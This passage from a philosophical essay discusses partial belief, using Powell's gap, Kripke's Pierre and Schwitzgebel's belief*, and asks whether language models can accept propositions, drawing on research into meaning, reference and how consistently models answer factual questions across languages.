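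Asked whether Anthony is dead, Tom might or might not say yes. Perhaps he once thought she was alive and hiding in the Andes, and he is slowly giving up this conspiracy theory. Unlike Tammy and Tim, he has no stable disposition either way. Powell's rule is that anyone stably disposed to accept a proposition believes it, and anyone stably disposed not to accept it does not. The rule doesn't cover people like Tom, who have neither disposition.

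Powell states this in words, but it helps to have numbers. Let $C$ be the kinds of ordinary circumstance in which a proposition $p$ comes up for a person. For each kind $c$, let $a(c)$ be the share of occasions on which the person accepts $p$, from 0 for never to 1 for always. Then:

$$\text{The person believes } p \text{ if } a(c) \ge 0.9 \text{ for nearly all } c \text{ in } C.$$

$$\text{The person does not believe } p \text{ if } a(c) \le 0.1 \text{ for nearly all } c \text{ in } C.$$

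If neither condition holds, the person is in the gap. Nobody can meet both conditions, because "nearly all" is more than half. At least one kind of circumstance would have to count toward both, and $a(c)$ can't be above 0.9 and below 0.1 at once. These figures are only illustrations. Powell gives none and leaves open how stable a disposition has to be.

A circumstance counts toward the test only if the person understands what is at issue. Someone who knows no Russian and hears a Russian sentence hasn't encountered the proposition it expresses. Occasional failures to accept a proposition also matter little. Powell imagines Jane, who knows that her brother Fred is a construction worker. On Fred's day off she sees him in the distance dressed like a businessman, doesn't recognize him, and doesn't accept that "he" is a construction worker. She still believes that Fred is one, and her failure was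 a fluke, as when a fragile glass survives a fall.

Averaging $a(c)$ can hide how acceptance varies across circumstances. Suppose the question whether London is pretty comes up forty times for each of three bilingual people, ten times in each of four kinds of circumstance. The table shows how often each person accepts that it is.

| Circumstance | Odile | Pierre | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks in French | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
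| Someone asks in English | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a trip with a French friend | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a trip with an English friend | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All occasions | 50% | 50% | 97.5% |

Claire believes that London is pretty. Odile and Pierre have the same average and are both in the gap, but for different reasons. Odile wavers in all circumstances, as Tom does, so knowing the circumstances wouldn't help predict her next answer. Pierre doesn't waver, and anyone who knows which language he is using can predict his answer every time. So anyone who says that a person is in the gap should also say what pattern of answers put them there.

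An acceptance rate of 50 percent also differs from a credence of 0.5. Someone who thinks it exactly as likely as not that London is pretty will say "I don't know" on all forty occasions. Her acceptance rate is zero, so she is outside the gap and doesn't believe that London is pretty.

The test compares kinds of circumstance so that the result won't depend on how often each kind arises. If Pierre spoke English on 99 days out of 100, his average rate of acceptance would fall to about 1 percent, but he would be just as divided as before. However, somebody has to decide what the kinds are. By dividing Pierre's English conversations into fifty kinds and leaving French as one, we could make him fail to accept the proposition in nearly all of them. Powell's wording is stricter and requires acceptance in each ordinary way of coming across a proposition. This stops us from changing the result by dividing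 Pierre's English more finely, but then a person who failed to accept a proposition under one strange wording could no longer count as believing it. There is probably no formula for this, so we have to judge whether an exception is as minor as an odd phrase or as significant as a whole language.

### Pierre in the gap

Powell argues that Pierre has neither a stable disposition to accept that London is pretty nor a stable disposition not to accept it, because he accepts it when the matter comes up in French but not when it comes up in English. Neither reaction is a fluke like Jane's, because Pierre systematically reacts differently to two ordinary ways of coming across the same proposition.

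The same goes for the proposition that London is not pretty, which Pierre accepts in English and rejects in French. We therefore have no grounds for saying that he has contradictory beliefs. In the version of the story where he has no opinion in English, he doesn't accept that London is not pretty in either language, so he doesn't believe it. Only the proposition that London is pretty is then in the gap between believing and not believing.

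Schwitzgebel also counts Pierre as an in-between case. He calls the pattern peripheral ignorance, meaning a person fails to fit a belief's stereotype because he doesn't know some related fact. Joe would be an example if he knew his fridge was full of Budweiser but didn't think Budweiser was beer.

This answer keeps the facts of Kripke's story and the translation of "Londres est jolie" as "London is pretty". It rejects, for both of Pierre's sentences, the strengthened disquotation principle, by which Pierre believes that London is pretty if and only if he is disposed to assent to the sentence. Powell also has to give up the simple principle in Pierre's case, because Pierre sincerely assents in French and Powell won't say that he believes. This is a disadvantage of Powell's answer, since Kripke thought the simple principle looked self-evident, and Salmon, who says that Pierre believes both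 things, can keep it. However, the simple principle remains a good rule for anyone whose assent in one setting matches the rest of their conduct, which is nearly everyone, nearly all the time.

Another problem is that Pierre met the condition for believing that London is pretty before he left France, but no longer meets it now that he has learned English. This looks like a result Kripke had already objected to, in which Pierre loses a belief without changing his mind.

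Powell replies that we can't say Pierre lost the belief that London is pretty, or that he changed his mind. If he had lost the belief and not regained it, he wouldn't believe it now. But under the test, we can't say either that he believes it now or that he doesn't.

This reply is consistent but still somewhat odd. When Pierre lived in France, we could truly say that he believed London was pretty. Now we can't, even though he would defend that opinion in French as firmly as ever. Kripke's electric shock case raises the same difficulty in reverse, because Pierre would go from the gap to believing that London is not pretty just by forgetting his French past.

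This is less strange if believing something depends on what a person does across a range of circumstances. Schwitzgebel compares half believers to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He would tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but he wouldn't say so to a friend who needs to print a dissertation. If he deletes the printing software, the computer becomes stable, although he has added nothing to it. Similarly, a shock that removes a person's exceptions to a pattern can leave them fitting it completely. People who think of a belief as a separate item in the mind will find this unconvincing, because on their view destroying one item shouldn't create another.

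When choosing a tour guide, Pierre's English friends may still say that he doesn't believe London is pretty. Powell allows that someone could make this true in their conversation by adapting the test to count only the circumstances that matter to guiding tourists. He prefers to say that the friends have good evidence for a claim that, strictly, they should not accept. Schwitzgebel is more relaxed about such remarks and thinks a simple yes or no can be good enough for a particular purpose.

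### "He believes it or he doesn't"

The obvious protest is that Pierre must either believe that London is pretty or not believe it, because there is no third possibility. If we answered that he does neither, we would be in trouble. To say that it isn't true that he believes it seems to be just another way of saying that he doesn't believe it, and that was one of the answers we wanted to avoid. Writing $B$ for "Pierre believes that London is pretty", the denial of "$B$ or not $B$" leads to a contradiction in ordinary logic:

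$$\neg(B \lor \neg B) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg B \land \neg\neg B$$

Powell avoids this by distinguishing between rejecting a claim and denying it. Denying a claim means accepting its negation, while rejecting it only means declining to accept it, so one can reject both a claim and its negation. He takes the idea from Scott Soames, who applied it to the liar paradox, the puzzle about whether the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true.

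Soames uses an invented word to show how rules can leave a case undecided. Suppose someone introduces "smidget" with two rules: any adult as short as certain people around four feet tall is a smidget, and any adult as tall as certain people at least five feet tall is not. Mr. Smallman's height is halfway between the two groups. The rules don't cover him, so we should accept neither "Mr. Smallman is a smidget" nor "Mr. Smallman is not a smidget". Inventing a third status for him would be a mistake, like thinking that six divided by zero is a special number called "undefined".

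If "believes" works like this, we can decline to accept that Pierre either believes that London is pretty or doesn't, without denying it. The puzzle's contradiction then can't arise, because we accept neither half. This is more careful than calling both halves untrue, but it is uncomfortable, since most people would accept "he believes it or he doesn't" about anyone. Some philosophers who study vague words like "tall" accept that a man of middling height is either tall or not, because he would fall on one side or the other wherever we drew the line, but they won't say which. We could treat Pierre the same way. On either approach, the question "Does he believe it?" has no correct yes or no answer.

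Kripke warned that describing all the facts in other terms doesn't answer his question. The gap addresses this warning by explaining why the question has no answer. The explanation wasn't designed around Pierre, since Tom, who speaks one language and uses one name for Susan B. Anthony, is in the gap too. Powell calls his account a toy and doesn't claim to have found the right theory of belief. He aimed to show that this kind of answer is worth pursuing.

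### Are beliefs patterns at all?

Moore and Botterill's main objection is that beliefs have no typical dispositions for a person to match. How someone acts on a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock won't drink from it, but Socrates was sure that his did and drank it anyway. Someone who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena hardly affects most people's conduct, except that they may say so if somebody asks and they want to be helpful.

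The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems tied to particular behavior only because many of us like beer and share customs about guests. A person who abhors alcohol might throw the beer out or leave the house. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are unlike character traits. A greedy person tends to behave in recognizable ways, but a belief is a piece of information that someone can use in any number of ways, or never use.

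They also ask what the belief could consist of when someone doesn't fit the stereotype. An albino tiger is still a tiger because it has a tiger's underlying nature. If a belief had a similar underlying nature, Schwitzgebel's theory would no longer be about patterns.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* gives an example that helps with both points. People who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous normally refuse to wear them, but one of them might wear a pair to put off an unwelcome suitor. Schwitzgebel counts this willingness among the dispositions that make up the belief. Likewise, someone who believes that a cup contains hemlock will avoid it if he wants to live and may drink it if he has resolved to die. Socrates also fits the pattern, once we include what people with unusual desires would do.

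This reply adds desires to the pattern, so a theory that tried to define belief without mentioning the mind couldn't use it. Schwitzgebel isn't attempting such a definition, and he accepts Roderick Chisholm's point that we can't describe what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning their other beliefs and desires. For example, Geronimo may believe that his aunt is about to arrive at the railroad terminal, but he is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has a fair idea of the way.

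Moore and Botterill anticipate such an answer and think it gets the explanation backwards. The list of dispositions would be endless, and the information that there is hemlock in the cup connects its items. They compare this approach to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on every form of transport, including limping. They have a point, because we can easily add new items to the list when we already know what the belief is about and can work out what a person with a given desire would do. Schwitzgebel could reply that we extend our idea of a character trait in the same way, but this is less convincing for traits that have no content.

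The test of stable acceptance can survive this objection even if Schwitzgebel's theory can't. It requires only that we can tell when someone treats a proposition as true, not that each belief has its own typical feelings and actions. Drinking hemlock in order to die is one way of treating it as true that the cup contains hemlock. For Napoleon's death, we can tell mostly from people's answers and inferences, and we can excuse those who don't feel like answering, as Kripke does with his proviso about reticence. Moore and Botterill agree that a person's dispositions are evidence of what they believe. Representationalists can therefore use the test as evidence of belief without accepting it as a definition. They will want to know more about what causes a mixed result, since the results for Ben and Konstantin's friend may be mixed for quite different reasons.

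### Belief without experience

Schwitzgebel includes experiences in his patterns because we care about them when we ask what people believe. A woman who wonders what a friend thinks of her new boyfriend's dungarees wants to know the friend's private thoughts as well as what she will say. If someone said everything a believer would say while inwardly thinking the opposite, we would hesitate to call them a believer.

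If language models have no experiences, then on this view they are in the gap between believing and not believing every proposition, however reliably they answer. We could not then use the word "believes" to distinguish a fact that a model gets right in every setting from one that it gets right only in Arabic. We also can't expect to find out soon whether models have experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks that the present consensus that they don't may break down, and that we lack scientific tools that all sides would accept.

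He therefore introduces a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model believes* a proposition $p$ if it meets roughly these conditions:

- When someone asks about $p$ directly, it consistently answers that $p$ or something to the same effect.
- It often outputs $p$ when $p$ is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies $p$ or produces text that would normally express ignorance of it, and the same holds for obvious consequences of $p$.
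- When $p$ and its other beliefs* plainly imply some further claim that matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs that claim or enters a state that makes it easier to output later.
- All these dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against $p$.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel tried some questions on the models of the time. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes neither. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. He judged that neither model had beliefs* about these things, but that models were already stable enough about Paris being the capital of France to believe* that. These examples illustrate the concept but don't show what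 later models can do.

The conditions for belief* are close to the test of stable acceptance, although they put more weight on inference and Schwitzgebel sets no thresholds. He recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Someone who thinks real belief requires experience can still apply the test to language models and take the results to be about belief*. Lacking experience would make a model fall short of belief equally for every proposition, whereas how far it falls short because of unstable answers varies by proposition.

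Schwitzgebel expects the asterisk to disappear from everyday speech. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, and somebody has moved them, people will say the robot believes the pills are still there. That will help them explain where it went, and few will ask whether it felt anything.

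## A machine that answers questions: can it accept anything?

Only something that accepts propositions can accept them stably, and a machine might print true sentences without accepting any of them. In "Deciding to Believe", an essay in *Problems of the Self* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a machine that prints true answers. He thinks the machine has something less than belief, because it can't be insincere. Like a station departure board, it can be wrong but can't lie. A person who believes that a train leaves at noon can say that it leaves at one, or say nothing, so what she asserts depends on a decision as well as a belief, while Williams's machine has no such choice.

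### Sincerity, reflection and understanding

Kripke's disquotation principle lets us infer belief only from the assent of a normal speaker who is sincere and has reflected. It isn't obvious that a language model can be sincere, but it has more freedom than a departure board. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a teacher who thinks that Lyon is the capital of France. It will say so, and go back to saying Paris when the role-play ends. So its output depends on its instructions as well as on the information in its weights, and the two can conflict.

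This may not be insincerity. To be insincere is to say what one doesn't believe, so we can't call a model's answer insincere without knowing what the model believes, if anything. In practice, we can exclude answers that a user has asked a model to fake, much as Kripke's condition excludes actors. But that doesn't show that the remaining answers are sincere.

Reflection is easier to find. Kripke required it to exclude people who weren't paying attention, and models make mistakes that look like inattention. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "This boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that models have given this answer even when the riddle says that the mother died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals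 of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know that the story is about Noah. We wouldn't conclude that they believe Moses built the Ark. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has a chance to catch such a mistake, much as a person does by stopping to think.

The remaining question is whether models understand what they say. They follow normal usage closely and can explain most words they use, but some philosophers argue that they mean nothing by those words.

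### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions.
2. Language models don't have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If this is right, a model that outputs "London is pretty" hasn't said that London is pretty, and it is hard to see how it could have accepted that proposition by outputting the sentence.

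To support the first premise, they describe a woman named Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, so "bat" must have meant the animal. Her intention, rather than her audience's interpretation, determined the word's meaning.

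Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of unambiguous words. A string of letters means what it does in English only because of conventions that could have been different. A speaker has to follow one set of conventions, as when she uses "boot" in the British way for part of a car. They don't require her to think about any of this. For Sita to intend the animal, it is enough that her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

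They give several reasons to think that models lack even these undemanding intentions. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match the units that carry meaning. It represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the design specifies that a model's vectors stand for words. And when someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about trains, while a model asked the same question calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

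The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Each occurrence of the word starts with the same vector, but the network then changes it layer by layer in response to the surrounding words. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) cites work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, which found that the changed vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. So a model can have one internal state for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and one of these states may lead it to output "bat". On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intention, that seems to meet part of what an intention requires.

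They could answer that these clusters are still only patterns, open to many interpretations, but one could say the same about patterns of activity in Sita's brain. Something besides the pattern has to connect either the clusters or the brain activity to bats.

### Borrowed reference

Externalists in the philosophy of language, including Kripke, think that a word is connected to a thing largely by the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved it. When Luke texts the same claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Although his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, he is talking about Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants left a trail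 in the sand that happened to look like Luke's sentence, it wouldn't be about anyone.

A model trained on text about Peano might be in Luke's position. It has encountered only words, but those words already had histories connecting them to things. Mandelkern and Linzen compare it to Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send sensible messages, we would presumably accept that his words referred to things he had never seen. Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, and that isolation from the world is no reason to say otherwise, though they don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

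Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also takes an intention. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. That person hasn't borrowed the reference, because the hearer must intend to use the name as the people he got it from use it. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but point out that small children use names successfully, so the intention can't be very sophisticated. They leave open whether models have it. Meaning is therefore a poor place to start in finding out whether models have beliefs, because we would first need to know whether they have intentions.

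### A library that invents names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first try to explain the meaning of a machine's output without appealing to intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and sets it off, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because the copy's meaning derives from the original. Nobody needs to have intended anything when the machine ran.

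A simple program can show how the new sentences that language models write could also have derived meaning. The program replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program copied the words and kept the sentence's structure. A program that picks single words at random might also print a sentence by luck, but it would be meaningless, like a sentence formed by wind in sand. Lederman and Mahowald think that models resemble the name-swapping program, because a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

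Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a community that uses all the sentences of English with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as one trained on ours, so they conclude that models respond to patterns in text and not to whether it is intelligible. However, the community's text would be intelligible to the people who wrote it. Externalists also accept that two speakers who are exactly alike inside can mean different things by "water" if the liquid in their rivers is different.

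Derived meaning is not enough for acceptance, though. A library contains the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the library doesn't accept that he was. If models only pass on meaning as libraries do, they can produce true and meaningful answers without accepting any of them.

Lederman and Mahowald's problem of new names is a reason to think that models do more. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text, where nobody calls him that. In another version of the task, a model would draw a picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which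 didn't exist until it drew them.

If the model has no intentions of its own, perhaps a person's intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated answers during training.** But models that never had this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- **The makers of the model.** A thermometer can report a temperature nobody has thought of because its maker intended its readings to be about temperature. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
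- **The user who wrote the prompt.** But a program that generates prompts at random might produce the same request by chance, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** But if readers could give a text its meaning, they could do so for writing made by the wind, or for a frog whose croak before wet weather sounds like "rain".

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest solution is that the model intended to use the name for Robespierre. Interpretationists can say this without looking for a special inner state, because they credit a system with beliefs and intentions if doing so gives predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to work out. Suppose a model makes up the claim that a professor named Lu teaches at Harvard. If we say that it believes this, we can predict that it will also place Lu's office in Cambridge. Nobody could make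 that prediction by multiplying out the model's weights by hand. Lederman and Mahowald add that if a model contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would have to say it believed nothing.

The argument depends on how sure we are that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, especially when no person asked for the text. One could say that the name only seems to refer, and Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to this view. They present the new names as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, which seems about right.

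Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can learn from what models produce. They say we give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending a competent speaker wrote them. When a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, we take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. Someone who agrees with them can still use the test of stable acceptance by treating "the model accepts that London is pretty" as short for "the model produces sentences that we would read as saying so". The test would still distinguish models that do this in every language from those that do it only in French.

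### Explaining the beliefs away

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Several readers took him to mean that no chatbot could have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he didn't mean this and regrets the wording. Following Wittgenstein, he asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not what belief ultimately is.

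Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as people add to the system. A bare model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger program. A simple chatbot at least behaves in some way, so it is natural to say that it thinks you wrote a certain paper. But nobody can tell it to go and check whether a pot is full of water. He thinks words like "belief" were originally used in situations like this, where someone looks and then changes what they say. Models that can see images, search the web or control a robot come closer to such situations.

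Many current chatbots can do at least some of these things, so by Shanahan's standard we need less caution with them than with the simple chatbot. The pot also seems more relevant to some beliefs than to others. Most people, for example, learned that Paris is the capital of France from other people's words and have never gone to check.

Others argue that models have no beliefs because they only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this a fallacy, and Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare it to saying that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, anyone making this argument must show that explaining an answer by token prediction competes with explaining it by a belief, and that prediction is the better explanation.

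It is hard to show that token prediction rules out belief as an explanation of a model's output, or that it is the better explanation. We can explain a woman's behavior by her neurons and also by her beliefs, and we don't usually think we have to choose. Token prediction is also not a very informative explanation, because it would fit any output. Saying that a model has a certain belief or ability is more informative because it lets us predict what the model will do next, and the prediction could be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues do think that token prediction is a sufficient explanation in some cases. Models are trained on many descriptions of human feelings, and this may fully explain why they produce such descriptions themselves. By the same reasoning, a model's saying "I believe that Paris is in France" is weaker evidence of belief than its planning a sensible train journey.

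Arguments from inconsistency hold that a model lacks an ability if it fails when someone slightly changes the task. A tutor may similarly suspect that a student has memorized the answers if he does well only on the arithmetic tests she wrote. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model's failure may have a better explanation. For example, models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters, so the problem is more in how they take in the word than in how they count.

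This is a fair reply to the claim that models have no beliefs at all, but we can't ignore inconsistency when we ask whether a model has a particular belief. An explanation of why the model can't say in English where Al Shashai is from might excuse the failure, as Joe's stinginess excuses his silence about his beer. Or it might only explain why the model half believes that Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia.

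Fodor's representationalist account may leave out a lot of what human beliefs involve, but Grzankowski and colleagues think it still describes a simple kind of mental state. If a model meets the conditions, we can say that it has beliefs of this kind. They conclude with the working hypothesis that models sometimes have such beliefs.

### Judging someone else's assertions

If models make assertions, we might hope they understand why nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Zheng and colleagues tested this with 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". They turned each one into an absurd sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They asked 12 models whether a speaker who sincerely said each sentence made sense. Overall, like people, the models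 accepted the absurd sentences less often than the coherent ones and more often than the contradictions. Rewording the absurd sentences generally didn't make the models more likely to accept them.

The models were much more likely to accept the absurd sentences when Robin was reading the first half off a worksheet, but the classroom setting may have made odd remarks seem more acceptable. To check, the researchers also had Robin say in the classroom, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on her worksheet. The classroom raised acceptance of this sentence by only 10 percentage points, compared with 40 for the sentences she read, and lowered it by 4 when the models reasoned. So most of the models were responding to whether she was asserting or reading.

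One way to reach such judgments is to think about when Robin would say a given sentence. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that she is in situation $s$, and $S(u \mid s)$ the probability that she would say $u$ there. A listener who hears $u$ can then work out how likely each situation is:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say $u$ in situation $s$, then $S(u \mid s)$ is zero, and a listener who hears $u$ should rule out $s$.

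Zheng and colleagues asked each model what Robin would say in each of 12 situations. Separately, they asked which of those situations she might be in when she says the absurd sentence. In one situation, she has good evidence that, for example, a skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models answered that she would say it wasn't safe, and that she wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when the prompt said she had said this, they selected the same situation as a possible explanation.

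Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Without it, models allowed between 2 and 34 percent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. With it, they allowed between 27 and 58 percent.

The researchers also examined 1,741 pieces of the models' written reasoning. When the models knew nothing about Robin's situation, they invoked a rule in 70 percent of the pieces, by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected her sentence. They never worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but here it fits the mismatches. Larger models may do better, as 11 of the 12 models tested were open models with at most 36 billion parameters.

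Zheng and colleagues leave to philosophers the question of whether the models' own outputs are assertions. This is separate from how the models judge Robin's sentence. Small children assert things long before they can explain what is wrong with that sentence, and someone could learn to mark such sentences as absurd in a language she never used to tell anyone anything. A better sign that a model has asserted something is that it keeps treating what it said as true in its later answers and actions.

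## A model that answers differently in different languages

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in the German versions of his films. Researchers compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia and found an article about Meister only in the German one, so a language model that has learned this fact probably learned it in German. If the model treats the fact as true, it should give the same answer when someone asks in English or Korean.

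### How often the answers agree

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built a test from facts of this kind. They found articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. A language model wrote 384 questions about these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, and people checked the questions and translations. The models being tested had to answer from memory. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the language of the original article, it also answered correctly in another language 65 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 67 percent.

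Facts carried over more easily between languages with the same script. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and its results were about as good as theirs. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in Indonesian every question it got right in German, but it answered correctly in Japanese only 23.5 percent of those it got right in Portuguese. Both figures are rough because each is based on fewer than 30 questions.

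Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, put the same questions to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered correctly in both languages about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Part of this improvement may come from the newer models having learned more facts. Goldman and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family learned more facts, but that the share that carried over between languages hardly rose beyond 14 billion parameters.

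Models also give conflicting answers across languages about facts that people have written about in many languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) used facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. Accuracy was 66.5 percent in English and 37.3 percent in Chinese. Answers in two languages agreed only 49.8 percent of the time, even with shared mistakes counted as agreement.

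Requiring the right answer in every language gives a much lower figure. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) has multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, was right about half the time, but it was right in all 12 languages for only 5.3 percent of the facts tested. If its results in different languages were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.03 percent. Its results are therefore clearly related across languages, though this may be partly because some facts are famous enough for it to have learned them separately in each one. Being right in all 12 languages is also a stricter standard than stable acceptance.

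Models are more consistent across languages when they only have to judge whether a claim is true. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 1,500 claims in eight languages. On average, a model that judged a claim correctly in English misjudged it in another language 15.7 percent of the time. The figure was 28.5 percent for Mistral-7B and 9.7 percent for the larger Qwen-32B.

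### Failing to recall a fact

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) divides recall into three stages. The model first identifies the relation the question is about, in a way that doesn't depend on the language. It then finds the answer, and finally converts it into the language of the question. Errors often arise in this last stage, so a model can find the right answer internally and still output a wrong one.

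Ahmad and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. For each claim, they compared the model's own verdict with that of a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. They scored both by how often a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Arabic claims, the small model Llama-3B scored 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.871. Across all eight models, scores were 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. The researchers attribute a little over half of this gap to weaker information about the claims and the rest to the models' failure to use information they had.

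A simplified version of an example they give shows how a model can fail to use what it has. Suppose a model's internal state after reading a claim is a pair of numbers, and its verdict depends only on the first number. In English, true claims produce (2, 1) and (2, −1), and false claims produce (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first number tells them apart. In Arabic, the same true claims produce (4, 7) and (6, 7), and the false ones (4, 3) and (6, 3). Now only the second number tells them apart, and the model ignores it. The remedy is to shift and rotate the Arabic states:

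$$h_{\text{corrected}} = (h - \mu_{\text{Arabic}})\,R + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

Here $h$ is the state, each $\mu$ is the average state for a language, and $R$ is a rotation. In the example, the Arabic average is (5, 5) and the English average is (0, 0). Subtracting (5, 5) from (4, 7) gives (−1, 2), and rotating the result a quarter turn clockwise gives (2, 1), which is where the claim would be in English.

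Ahmad and colleagues calculated such corrections from half of the claims and tested them on the other half. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The correction contained nothing about the claims in the second half, so the model must already have had information about whether those claims were true.

Names seem to cause much of the inconsistency. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently 12 fairly small models recalled facts across 17 languages and how well they translated the names involved. Models that were bad at translating names between two languages rarely recalled facts consistently between them, though being good at it didn't guarantee consistent recall. Adding the English name to a question in another language made the answers more accurate and more consistent.

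Piratla and colleagues got a similar result by writing the name in its original language within the question, which closed 60 to 70 percent of the gap between languages for Gemini 2.0 models. But a model doesn't always need to have seen a name in a given script to answer correctly. They found that the name Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet a question about which part of a goddess's body fell there got correct answers in almost every language.

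These models resemble Konstantin's old friend, who can't recall his name but might recognize it in a list. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. With no hint, 62 percent of the facts it knew carried over to another language. This rose to 70 percent when they told it which language the information was in, and to 76 percent when they also gave it the article's title. Some of that last gain may have come from titles that give away the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would. When they supplied the article's text in its original language, the figure was 96 percent. So the model had little trouble reading in one language and answering in another, and mainly had trouble recalling the fact.

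Diskind and colleagues let the models choose a language to reason in before answering in the language of the question. This raised agreement between languages from 49.8 to 70.8 percent. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it only to 58.5 percent, so part of the gain came from changing language. When a model attempted each question 13 times, at least one answer was right 86 percent of the time if each attempt was in a different language, and 76 percent of the time if all were in the language of the question. A single success among many attempts doesn't show that the model knew the answer all along.

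### Less certain in one language

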